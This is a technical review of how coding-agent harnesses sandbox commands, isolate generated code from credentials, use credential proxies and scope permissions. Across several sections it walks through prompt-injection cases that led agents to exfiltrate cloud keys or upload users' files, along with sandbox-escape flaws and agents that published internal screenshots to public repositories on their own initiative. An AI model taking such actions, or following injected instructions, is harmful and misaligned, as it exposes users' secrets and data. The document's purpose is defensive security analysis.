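Agents also need to know when the sandbox caused a failure. Cursor's agents at first kept retrying blocked commands without requesting more access. Cursor changed the command output to name the restriction that blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more access. The agents then performed significantly better on Cursor's internal tests. However, the change also produces more requests for someone to review.

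The limits themselves add little time. Joshi reports tens of milliseconds per command, with about 14 more when the list of rules is long. This delay is unlikely to matter compared with the time a model takes to choose its next command. On Linux, Cursor's slowest step is finding the files that the user wants hidden and replacing them with inaccessible copies.

### Which harnesses have a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven harnesses in July 2026 and found no common approach:

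| Isolation | Harnesses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Native sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI | Built in for macOS, Linux and Windows |
| Opt-in native sandbox | Claude Code | Uses Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime |
| Container or other back end | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes | Commands run in an environment such as a Docker container, depending on the back end |
| Opt-in worktree only | Mistral Vibe | The agent works in a separate copy of the project's files, with no operating-system sandbox |
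| None built in | Aider, Pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw | Any isolation has to come from outside the harness |

The entry for Claude Code comes from a March 2026 copy of its source code, but the current documentation still describes the sandbox as opt-in. A container back end protects the developer's machine only if the developer uses it. Hermes, for example, also has a local back end, where it relies on its rules about dangerous commands.

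Building a native sandbox takes thousands of lines of code. Codex needs a different mechanism for each operating system, including restricted access tokens for processes on Windows. But a project's size doesn't determine whether it has a sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode are both large, and their developers chose to work on checking commands and content instead.

### Whether a partial sandbox is worth having

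For security reasons, Pi, an open-source harness with a deliberately small core, has no built-in sandbox. According to its documentation, quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A developer who believes the sandbox is complete might stop reviewing commands or leave credentials within reach.

Anthropic's announcement of the Claude Code sandbox says that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" and that a compromised Claude Code can't steal a user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. But the current documentation calls the sandbox an incomplete boundary and warns that commands can read credential files by default. A developer who read only the announcement could reasonably expect more protection than the default settings provide.

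Users are also likely to misunderstand a sandbox when its vendor explains too little. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's later account of its sandboxes for providing that detail.

But a developer who runs Pi directly on a laptop, without a sandbox, gives its commands access to everything the account can reach. A sandbox with known gaps would still stop a mistaken command from deleting files elsewhere in the home folder, and could stop a malicious package from contacting an unapproved server. Anthropic says isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk. Commey's tests support this claim, since a command sandbox stopped some attacks but not most.

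Which argument is stronger depends on whether the developer keeps the existing checks after adding the sandbox. Even a partial sandbox adds protection if all of them stay in place, but its gaps matter much more if it replaces some of them, as it does in auto-allow mode. In a proposal for projects that handle unpublished security reports, Apache Magpie uses the sandbox alongside other checks. It combines a file sandbox with tool-permission rules and a wrapper that starts the agent in a clean environment, so that no single layer has to catch everything.

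Pi's current security guidance recommends running the whole harness inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox, and describes isolating only the built-in tools as narrower protection. Isolating the whole harness avoids many of the gaps in a per-command sandbox, but the developer has to set it up. If the outer boundary is a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox, the agent's programs still share the machine's kernel, and NVIDIA warns that a kernel flaw could give them control of the whole computer.

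## Running generated code apart from the agent

If the developer follows Pi's advice and runs the whole harness inside a container, a malicious package in the failing-test job can no longer reach the cloud key in the home folder. But the harness needs its own key to call the model, and that key is now in the same container as the package. Should the harness and the code it runs share a security context?

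Generated code shouldn't share the agent's credentials. Code that fixes a test has no use for the harness's key. Sharing the project's files is much easier to defend, because the test has to run against the real source code and tools. Sharing the network falls in between, since a test may need to reach a few servers but rarely needs unrestricted access.

### Four actors

Ubl and Arora divide an agentic system into four actors, each of which deserves a different amount of trust:

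- **The agent** is the model with its context and tools. It runs inside the harness, which Ubl and Arora would trust like any other backend service because developers write and deploy it in the usual way. They don't extend that trust to the agent, because prompt injection can influence it.
- **The agent's secrets** are the credentials the system needs to function.
- **Generated code** can do anything its programming language allows, which makes it the hardest of the four to reason about.
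- **The filesystem** includes the rest of the environment, whether that is a laptop or a server.

When the agent is separate from its harness, it should see only what it needs to know. For example, the harness can hold a database password so that the agent can query the database through a tool without seeing the password. Ubl and Arora also want tools to be narrow. An agent helping one customer should get a tool that can look up only that customer's data. If the tool accepted a customer number, an injected instruction could supply another customer's number.

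Ubl and Arora group all credentials together, but the failing-test job involves several kinds. The test never needs the harness's login to the model provider or the developer's cloud key, but it may need the database password. Moving the code elsewhere solves the problem for the login and the cloud key, but only partly for the password.

### Five arrangements

Ubl and Arora compare arrangements of the four actors. The table applies each one to a hostile script, perhaps from a malicious package, that runs during the failing test.

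| Arrangement | What the script could read | What it could change | What it could contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | Every file the developer can open, including the harness's login and the cloud key | Anything the developer can change, including the harness's settings | Any server the laptop can reach, with any credential it finds |
| Secrets injected, all else shared | The same files, except for secrets moved to the proxy | The same files, and data in services that accept the injected credentials | The same servers, with credentials it can use but not read |
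| One sandbox around harness and code | The project and the harness's login | The project and the harness's own files | Anything the harness can contact |
| Separate contexts | The project files in the code's sandbox | Those files | Whatever that sandbox's network rules allow, without the agent's credentials |
| Separate contexts with injected secrets | The project files in the code's sandbox | Those files, and data in services that accept the injected credentials | Whatever the network rules allow, with credentials it can use but not read |

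Injecting secrets means having a proxy outside the code's reach add them to outgoing requests. A team can do this without changing how anything else runs. The script can't keep the credential for later use, but it can still misuse it while running, for example to wipe the database. The developer also has to remove the real password from the .env file, or the script can read it there.

Putting the harness and the generated script in one sandbox protects the laptop but not the harness's login. The harness sends that login with every request to the model, so it must be able to read it. If the script runs in the same sandbox under the same account, the operating system lets the script read the login too.

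In *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, written for the agent-software company LangChain, Chase (2026) identifies the same risk and adds that a script could copy the agent's code and prompts. Chase also quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who points out that in a shared sandbox no part of the agent can have more access than its shell. If the harness has a tool for fetching web pages, the sandbox must allow that traffic, and generated code can then fetch pages without limit. Running the code in a separate context lets the harness reach the web without giving the code the same access.

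Generated code that runs in a separate context can still influence the harness, because the model reads what the code prints. A hostile script could print an instruction that leads the model to call a more powerful tool through the harness. The harness would then be a confused deputy, using its credentials on the script's behalf even though the script never holds them. Even the most secure arrangement therefore needs narrow tools. It also needs network rules, because a script in a separate sandbox with an open connection could send the source code anywhere.

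Vercel sells the isolated machines and the injection proxy that make up the arrangement Ubl and Arora rank highest. Cursor's cloud agents can also run commands in Vercel's sandbox while Cursor runs the harness. Ubl and Arora predict that separation will become standard, but they report no measurements of how many attacks it stops. Their argument is still sound because it depends only on what a process can read.

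OpenAI also recommends separating the harness from the machine that runs the code. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives protecting credentials from model-generated code as one reason. *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for this feature, describes running the harness inside the sandbox as "convenient for prototypes". For other uses, OpenAI would keep approvals, billing and audit logs outside the sandbox. If generated code could edit the audit log, the log would be poor evidence of what the code did.

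Ubl and Arora call the separation a straightforward change, because the agent already requests actions through tool calls and the harness can send those calls to another machine. This can work in an existing harness, Pi, whose tools let an extension redirect their operations, including to a small virtual machine, as Barbaste and colleagues found. The other machine also needs everything the command depends on, and providing that is harder than redirecting the command.

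### Containers and virtual machines as boundaries

A container gives a group of programs their own view of files and the network, but the programs still use the host computer's kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes the microVM, a virtual machine with a stripped-down kernel, as cloud providers' usual choice for running untrusted code. To reach the host, a hostile program would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine, and that software exposes less to attack than a full kernel does.

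Prasakis therefore considers containers weaker than microVMs, but doesn't rank microVMs against Seatbelt. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but can enforce a very restrictive policy. Some containers are stronger than the basic kind. Anthropic, for example, uses gVisor, which itself handles most of the requests a program makes to the kernel, so they don't go straight to the host.

The type of boundary matters less if the developer shares too much through it. A virtual machine's separate kernel gives little protection if the machine can write to the host's filesystem. According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, the security firm Accomplish AI reported that code in Cowork's local virtual machine could reach files on a Mac outside the folder the user had shared, and Anthropic released no specific patch.

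Anthropic reports that the established tools it relied on, including gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines, held up across its products, but a proxy its own engineers built did not. Separating the harness from the generated code requires more connecting parts such as proxies and shared folders, so a team that adopts this design should expect to spend its review time on them.

### What Anthropic changed, and why

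Anthropic has tried several of these arrangements. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. A hostile script has no access to the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own systems and isolating customers from one another. This setup wouldn't suit the failing-test job very well, because the container has no lasting workspace and can't open the repository on the laptop.

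Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts agents for other companies, started with everything in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this let the harness edit files directly and spared the engineers from designing interfaces between services. But generated code shared that container with credentials, so an attacker who got a malicious instruction to Claude could steal tokens by having it look around its own container, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

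Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from where generated code runs. It chose not to rely on narrowing what each token allowed, because it would have had to guess what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

Reliability was just as important a reason for the separation. When a container failed, the whole session was lost, and engineers could hardly investigate because the container often also held user data. Now the harness treats a container failure as a failed tool call and can start another container. The model can also begin work before any container exists. The median wait for its first output fell by about 60 percent, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90 percent. Much of that gain came from no longer preparing containers for sessions that never used them, so an agent that runs tests all day probably won't see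 the same improvement.

Cowork's first version put both the agent loop and the code it ran inside one virtual machine on the user's computer, where they could access a folder the user chose and Cowork's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside, in the computer's keychain. This design had an advantage over Claude Code's sandbox, where a process outside the boundary can allow a command to run unsandboxed. No process outside Cowork's virtual machine had the authority to make such an exception, whatever an injected prompt contained.

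When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork couldn't work at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution inside, so Claude can now respond and help find the fault even if the virtual machine fails. Anthropic reports "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that generated code can reach.

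That assessment is fair for shell commands, but it doesn't cover everything the agent does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, in local sessions the agent loop itself reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. The application's permission system now limits these actions instead of the virtual machine. Anthropic separately moved local tool servers onto the host because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it updated, and sometimes needed local programs such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs. For someone who uses several of these servers, the two changes together could weaken security by more than a minimal amount.

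According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, Cowork changed again on October 6, 2026, when new tasks on individual plans moved to Anthropic's servers. Users can't switch back. The agent loop and the code now run together in one temporary sandbox for each session.

Anthropic keeps the most valuable credentials out of the shared sandbox, so this design may be less of a step backwards than it looks by Ubl and Arora's ranking. Tokens for connected services stay elsewhere on Anthropic's servers, which call those services. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure. The sandbox holds some tokens, but they belong to one session and expire within hours.

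Prasakis's SideKernel, a sandbox for Macs, makes a similar choice. Claude Code and the code it writes share a microVM, while a proxy on the host holds the login. (The login is briefly inside the microVM if the user first signs in there.)

These designs fix the worst problem with a shared sandbox while leaving the harness inside it. A hostile script could still tamper with the harness or misuse a credential through the proxy. Cowork's short-lived tokens also rely on the kind of limit that Anthropic didn't want to depend on for Managed Agents, since anyone who steals a token can do whatever it permits until it expires. Still, if a team can make only one change, moving the credentials out of the sandbox probably protects more than moving the harness out.

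Running in the cloud also changes who holds the user's files. A cloud session can reach local files only through the desktop app while it is open, and only in folders the user has connected. When Claude needs a file, it fetches a copy, which Anthropic's servers then process. Running in the cloud protects the laptop from generated code, but it wouldn't suit a research group whose source code can't leave its own machines.

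### A trusted broker for builds

Roy's *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* describes a way to let a compiler read files that the agent can't, on machines the group controls. A trusted broker is a program that does one job for the agent using access the agent doesn't have.

A second user account owns the protected files and keeps them where the agent can't open them. To build the project, the agent sends a request that specifies only a revision of its code. The second account runs a fixed build recipe, which the agent can't edit, and returns a filtered version of the result.

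Because the recipe is fixed, the agent can't choose the compiler option that prints source code. Roy also considered SELinux, a Linux feature that can give the compiler different file access from the program that started it. But using SELinux requires control of the host's kernel, whereas an ordinary user can set up a broker.

The filter then becomes the hard part, because error messages can quote protected code. A filter that returns only "pass" or "fail" avoids this but gives the agent no information about why a build failed. A person also has to maintain the build recipe, a job the agent might otherwise have done.

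Roy therefore recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. If the group is still developing those files, a broker prevents the agent from helping with the work it was brought in to do. Roy's own project doesn't use a broker for its builds.

A broker is less effective for the failing test because a test runs the agent's code, while a build compiles it. If the second account held the database password and ran the test with it, the agent's code could read the password and hide it in the test's output. The developer would also have to keep the password away from the test process, or use one that isn't worth stealing.

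### Reasons to keep everything together

An agent on the developer's laptop starts in a working environment, with the right compiler and packages installed and the database running. *What we've learned building cloud agents* (Ma) reports Cursor's experience that a separate machine needs all of this rebuilt, and that mistakes are surprisingly hard to notice. An incomplete environment often produces no error. Instead, the agent does slightly worse work, and the developer may blame the model.

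Checks that an environment is ready can also be misleading. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which 90 percent of projects passed a check that looked for missing packages without running any code. Only 38 percent passed when the researchers loaded the packages. In a separate benchmark, 102 of 181 failures happened because agents stopped too early, after checks that didn't fully test whether the software worked.

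A test suite that loads in a new sandbox may still fail there, because some requirements, such as outside services, may appear only when the tests run. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a suite loads and how many of its tests pass. In the failing-test job, the suite could fail because the sandbox has no database. The agent might then "fix" the code to suit the sandbox, and the developer would find out only after running the test on the laptop.

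Someone then has to update the environment as the project changes. If a colleague upgrades a package and nobody updates the sandbox, the agent will test against a version the team no longer uses. Automated setup helps, but it also needs maintenance. Ma writes that Cursor ended up building what amounts to an IT department for agents, with its own network policies and credential management.

Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 were running a sandbox at the time. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight with having to set everything up again, and seven with sharing files. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, and 60 percent of the people without a sandbox had never considered one. Inconvenience may therefore explain less of the low adoption than vendors think. Prasakis recruited respondents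 through personal and university networks and treats the results as anecdotal.

Making a sandbox convenient can also weaken it. SideKernel automatically shares the current folder and makes services started inside the microVM available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could destroy files in that folder or expose a harmful service. Outgoing traffic is allowed unless the user turns on a switch that blocks everything except the connection to Claude.

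Companies may also hesitate because isolating the code could make damage harder to notice, even if it makes damage less likely. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine or its cloud sandboxes. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

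Sending each command to a remote machine also adds a delay, which Chase considers the main drawback of keeping the agent outside the sandbox. The delay matters most for an agent that runs many small commands. A container or virtual machine on the laptop avoids most of the delay but uses the laptop's memory.

Most of these arguments support giving generated code a realistic project environment, but none justifies giving it the harness's login or a cloud key that the test doesn't use. A good copy of the project can include the compiler, the packages and a database without the rest of the developer's account.

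### Separating each kind of access by a different amount

For the failing test, the developer could keep the harness on the laptop and run commands in a local container or virtual machine. The two would mainly share the project folder. The harness's login and the cloud key would stay outside the container or virtual machine, because the test needs neither.

The developer can also set different access for different folders. Cowork has three settings for a shared folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The agent's code could have write access to the source and read-only access to a folder of sample data. Sharing a copy of the repository would be safer than sharing the original, since a script that deleted everything would destroy only the copy. The developer would review the changes before bringing them into the original, because any code the agent wrote will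 later run outside the sandbox.

The harness and the code also need different network access. The harness must reach the model provider, but the test doesn't need to. If the project is missing a package, the sandbox could connect to an approved registry to install it, then run the test with outside connections off. A malicious package might still run during installation, but the sandbox would contain no valuable credentials for it to send.

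The database is the hardest part to separate. Most tests could run against a temporary database inside the sandbox, filled with invented records and using a password that opens nothing else. If the tests pass, the developer can be fairly confident in the fix without having shared the real password. But some faults appear only with the company's actual data. To reproduce one, the code needs a way to use a real credential, and running it on a separate machine doesn't limit what it can do to the database once it connects.

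## Letting generated code use credentials without holding them

When a fault appears only with the company's real data, the failing test has to log in to the real database with the real password. The usual way to allow this is to give the test's code a copy of the password. Most passwords, keys and tokens are bearer credentials, meaning a service accepts them from anyone who has a copy, on any machine. A test that needs the password for one second can keep it for later use or send it to someone else who can use it.

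*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and finds four recurring weaknesses: bearer credentials that the agent and everything else on the machine can reach, safeguards that run inside the agent, credentials that allow more than the task needs, and services that can't tell an agent from its user.

### How keys reach generated code

A credential usually reaches generated code by one of four routes:

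| Route | Example | What the code gets |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | A GitHub token set in the terminal | A copy of the token, inherited from the parent process |
| Login file | The cloud key in the home folder | A copy of the key, if the code opens the file |
| Project secret file | The database password in .env | A copy of the password, if the code opens the file |
| Key agent | An SSH key for logging in to a server | Use of the key, but no copy |

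A script can log in as the developer through a key agent, but it can't copy the key to use later. The other three routes give the script the key itself. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, argue that the usual arrangement fails because an agent that can use a bearer credential can also reveal it.

Developers keep using insecure ways to supply credentials because they are conventional. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks for building agents guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family of attacks that searches the usual places, including more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths. In 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.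 Ganesan notes that the malicious versions ran AI coding tools already installed on those machines to help with the search.

Keys can also reach the model through a program's output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found skills that print their settings for troubleshooting. On an ordinary server, that output might go to a log, but an agent's harness puts it in the model's context, where anyone who can talk to the agent can ask for it.

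### When the user's own request contains the attack

In a February 2026 exercise, according to Anthropic, a researcher playing the attacker emailed a prompt with a casual request to run it. When pasted into Claude Code, the prompt led it to send out an Anthropic employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This attack worked consistently, but because every run used the same prompt, the figure doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general.

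A check based on user intent compares an action with what the user requested. It can catch an action prompted by an instruction hidden in a README, because the user never asked for that action. In this exercise, the instruction was in the user's own message, so the action matched the request. Anthropic writes that a classifier had nothing unusual to catch, and that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

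A reviewer could still refuse to send cloud keys to an unfamiliar address, whoever asks. That rule depends on the key and the address rather than on intent, but a model applying it can make mistakes. Hiding the credentials file from the agent would have been more dependable.

The prompt remained a risk after the exercise. When Anthropic staff discussed it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

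### Leaks without an attacker

The security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 GitHub repositories, including database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials, according to *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026). Claude Code's option to stop asking for approval of a command caused the leak.

According to a first-hand account from ironPeak, Claude Code saves command approvals to a settings file in the project, including any passwords in the commands. The account's author, who works in security, had added that file to a repository without noticing. A sandbox around the commands wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the harness itself writes the file.

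An agent can also leak a credential while doing an ordinary job. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tasks that test for this. In one, the user asks the agent to summarize a project's settings, which include credentials, in a shared document and email the link to colleagues. The agent copies the credentials into the document. In another, the agent reads a password to debug a database connection. Much later in the same conversation, the user asks for a document that gives the database's address, and the agent includes the password, which is still in its context.

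Jha and colleagues point out that repository scanners can miss leaks while an agent works, because scanners examine stored files and a command's output may never be saved to a file. A scanner could find the passwords in Apiiro's repositories, but only after they were public.

### Removing and hiding keys

The simplest remedy is to keep keys away from commands that don't need them. Joshi distinguishes secrets that a harness can identify by location, such as cloud logins and SSH keys, from those it can identify only by name, such as an .env file. An .env file is harder to hide without breaking builds and tests.

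One option Joshi gives is to remove environment variables with secret-like names, along with the agent's own credential, before running a command. A tool that needs a token then has to get it through an explicit approval. This takes little effort and catches the obvious cases, but it could easily miss a password inside a variable with a harmless name, such as one that holds a database's full address.

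Hiding files has similar gaps. Joshi mentions backup copies, whose names may not match the rule that hides the original. Hiding a whole configuration file can also break tools that read it every time they run. For example, every git command fails if the sandbox hides git's global settings. The harness can instead hide only the part with the credential, or leave the file readable and accept the risk.

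Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, tested a stand-in for a typical command-line sandbox that hid a short list of the best-known credential folders, including those for SSH keys and Amazon cloud logins. Commands could still read four of ten credential files, including the logins for the JavaScript and Python package registries. Claude Code's sandbox hides even less by default.

On Linux, Aegis OS, Zhao's own system, replaces the home folder with an empty one and restores only the compilers and other tools that builds need, so a key in an unexpected place is hidden too. On macOS, it hides files that match a list of patterns. It blocked all ten reads on both systems, but the macOS list includes the folder the test uses as its example of an unexpected place, so the macOS result is weak evidence that the system protects keys its designer didn't think of.

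Hiding can't protect the database password, since a test that needs the real database can't run without it.

### Tokens that allow less and expire sooner

If the code has to hold a credential, the developer can choose one that is less useful to a thief. A scoped token permits only certain actions, and a short-lived token stops working after minutes or hours.

Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones.

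Anthropic similarly argues that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data. In the failing-test job, a read-only account would stop the agent from wiping tables that colleagues use. It wouldn't stop the code from copying customer records, and it wouldn't work if the test has to write to the database. Narrow tokens also require someone to guess which permissions are harmless, and Anthropic declined to make that guess for Managed Agents.

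Short-lived tokens help because people are slow to fix leaks. Sonar cites a Verizon report in which the median time to fix a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. A one-hour token would have expired long before then. But malware can use a token as soon as it finds one, so a short lifetime protects much better against a leak that someone discovers later than against a theft in progress.

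The Shai-Hulud worm stole tokens for publishing packages and used them to put copies of itself into packages that its victims maintained. Ganesan traces this to long-lived tokens that worked from any machine. A standard called DPoP makes it harder to use a stolen token from another machine by tying the token to a private key, without which the token is useless. If the key stays in secure hardware, a thief can't take both. Code running on the developer's machine might still get the program that controls the key to approve a request, so DPoP prevents misuse from other machines more reliably than misuse from the developer's own.

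### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy adds credentials to approved requests so the code never receives them. In Zhao's design, the sandbox contains a placeholder instead of a token. The code puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real token if the request meets the rules for that token. If a malicious package sends the placeholder to its author, the author can't use it as a token.

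*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that handles tool calls in a similar way, replacing the placeholders with real credentials only after it has authorized the call. A tool that bypasses the gateway therefore doesn't get the credentials. This is an advantage of credential proxies over filters that only inspect traffic, because code that gets around such a filter gains access.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a proxy for agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in shell startup files, .env files, and configuration files that any user could read. The proxy runs beside each agent's container and holds all the keys, including the one for calling the model. It also limits which servers the agent can contact, how often, and how much data it can send.

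Claude Code on the web, which runs coding sessions in cloud sandboxes, has a proxy specifically for git. Suppose the agent has fixed the failing test in one of these sessions and tries to push the change, which means uploading it to GitHub. According to Anthropic, the request goes through these steps:

1. The git program in the sandbox sends the change to the proxy with a scoped credential made for this purpose. The sandbox contains no GitHub token.
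2. The proxy verifies the scoped credential.
3. The proxy checks the contents of the request, including whether the change is going to the right repository and to the branch configured for the session. A branch is a separate line of changes within a project.
4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and sends the request on.

A malicious package could steal the scoped credential, but GitHub shouldn't accept it because it is for the proxy. The proxy would block any attempt to overwrite the project's main branch, even if the real token allowed it. The package could still add harmful code to the permitted branch, and a colleague or a build server might later run it.

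This works partly because the proxy can interpret git requests well enough to check what they will do. Other services need their own proxies. The proxy that Ubl and Arora describe adds credentials to web request headers, but a database driver usually sends its password through the database's own protocol. For the failing test, the developer would need a broker that supports that protocol, or a tool that runs queries for the code.

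Jin and colleagues extend the idea beyond web requests with a local broker that carries out SSH actions itself. They have built a prototype and planned its evaluation. Some products already include credential proxies, but Jha and colleagues still list brokered credentials and better control of agents' output among important open research directions.

### Theft and misuse

A credential proxy prevents generated code from stealing a key, but not from misusing it while the code runs. A thief can use a stolen key from any machine until the developer replaces it, whereas misuse through the proxy ends when the developer shuts down the session. Anything the script did before then, such as deleting the company's data, may still be permanent.

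The proxy's rules determine how much misuse is possible. Zhao describes a proxy that adds a GitHub token to any request for GitHub's API. The agent may need that token to work on a project's issues, but it can also use the same address to publish the source code as a public snippet. Zhao's proxy therefore ties each token to a method, such as reading or deleting, and to the path that identifies a particular repository. It also searches outgoing requests for anything that looks like a secret.

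Zhao tested the proxy with ten attempts to send a token to the wrong site, use it for a forbidden action, or include a secret in an otherwise permitted request. The proxy blocked all ten. Zhao designed both the attacks and the defence, so the test mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. An agent could still put part of the source code in a comment on a permitted issue, and a search for keys wouldn't detect it.

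Keeping the real keys in one place also makes that place a target. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published in November 2026, describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could let a third-party agent package get a developer's real keys after a single approval. Version 0.55.0 fixed the flaw.

### What an approved address allows

The attack on Claude Cowork succeeded without stealing any of the user's credentials. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account, using the attacker's own API key, which was in the same file. The upload used the file storage function of Anthropic's API. The proxy allowed it because it checked only the address, which Cowork has to contact to call the model.

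Hiding the user's keys wouldn't have prevented the upload, because the attacker supplied the only key it needed. The sandbox also worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant". Approving an address lets the code use every function available there, including ones the developer doesn't know about.

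Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that passes only API requests carrying the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data for the code. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by any other customer's program. However, because the proxy runs in the virtual machine, a program with full control of that machine could presumably interfere with it.

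Ubl and Arora describe another way to stop an attacker from substituting a key. Their proxy replaces any credential header the code has set with the approved one. With that design, the upload would probably have gone to the user's own account. Rejecting the request seems better when possible, because it also shows that something tried to use the wrong key.

Ganesan describes a 2026 incident in which a crafted title on a proposed code change took over several coding agents running on build servers. The agents leaked the repository's secrets through the code-hosting service. Blocking that service would have stopped the leak, but the agents needed it to do their jobs.

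A list of approved addresses also depends on the software that enforces it. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the startup AIR found a network-filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data reach unapproved servers, and that Vercel had not yet found a patch in October.

Agents can misuse an approved address even without an attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images publicly on GitHub while working for developers at over 300 organizations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked for before-and-after screenshots with their proposed changes, but GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images. The agents therefore created new public repositories for the images and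 linked to them.

In 93 percent of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, where a check of the company's own repositories wouldn't find it. Secret scanners wouldn't have helped much either, because they read text. The agents needed GitHub, but not permission to create public repositories. A token limited to the project, or a proxy that checked the repository as Claude Code's git proxy does, could have blocked the mistake.

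### Whose identity an agent should use

If an agent uses the developer's own token, GitHub attributes the agent's changes to the developer, so an investigator can't easily tell who did what. Cancelling the token to cut off the agent also removes the access it gives the developer.

Cowork's virtual machine avoids some of this by holding a limited token for one session instead of the user's credentials. Cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's login. But Anthropic considers it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions. It tentatively suggests that a blend may work best.

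An agent with its own identity can start with no access and receive only what its job requires, and its actions appear separately in every log. But someone has to manage another account, and if several people share the agent, it can become a confused deputy. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll records might get them by asking an agent that is allowed to. An agent that inherits each user's permissions avoids that problem, but it starts with access to everything the user can reach.

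Ganesan proposes a design that combines the two. Each agent gets its own key for each service, stored in secure hardware. The service links that key to a named person's account and can cancel it separately. The person signs a mandate that lists the services and actions the agent may use and sets an expiry date. A program outside the agent's control checks every request against the mandate before signing in. The person must also approve, possibly on a phone, each action the mandate marks as risky, such as publishing a package. The harness supplies the service's address from the live connection, so an injected instruction can't make the agent log in to an attacker's site with a key meant for another service.

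If the employee in Anthropic's exercise had used such a system for the cloud account, Claude would have had no reusable key in a file to send. Claude could still have followed instructions in the pasted prompt to do anything the mandate allowed. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and users could tire of approving requests on a phone, as they do with permission prompts in a terminal.

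Services also have to recognize both identities. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, already lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for that user. But Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers for agents in which only 8.5 percent used OAuth, while 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens.

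## Fitting permissions to the task

Scoped tokens, sandboxes and lists of approved servers can all restrict code narrowly, but someone has to choose the limits. Jha and colleagues want permissions to follow from the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failing test can't also change the pipeline that builds and releases the software. But a request to fix a test doesn't list the files and servers needed to do it. The developer may not know which settings file the test runner reads, or whether a package needs the network, until something breaks.

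### Removing permissions one at a time

One way to learn whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and see whether the task still gets done. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to rules files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell an agent how to work in a project. An attacker who can edit one of these files can add a request for access unrelated to the developer's task.

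In their example, the developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rules file contains an extra instruction to upload an archive to another machine. Aletheia tests the file in five steps:

1. A language model translates the rules file into separate permissions. Here there are three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the other machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all three, along with a baseline of ordinary access, such as editing the source file.
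3. Aletheia restores the project and runs the agent again with one permission missing. It repeats this for each permission.
4. After every run, it applies the same tests to the renamed function.
5. If the tests pass both with and without a permission, Aletheia reports that permission as unnecessary and the file as suspicious.

The agent receives the same rules file each time, upload instruction included. Only the sandbox changes.

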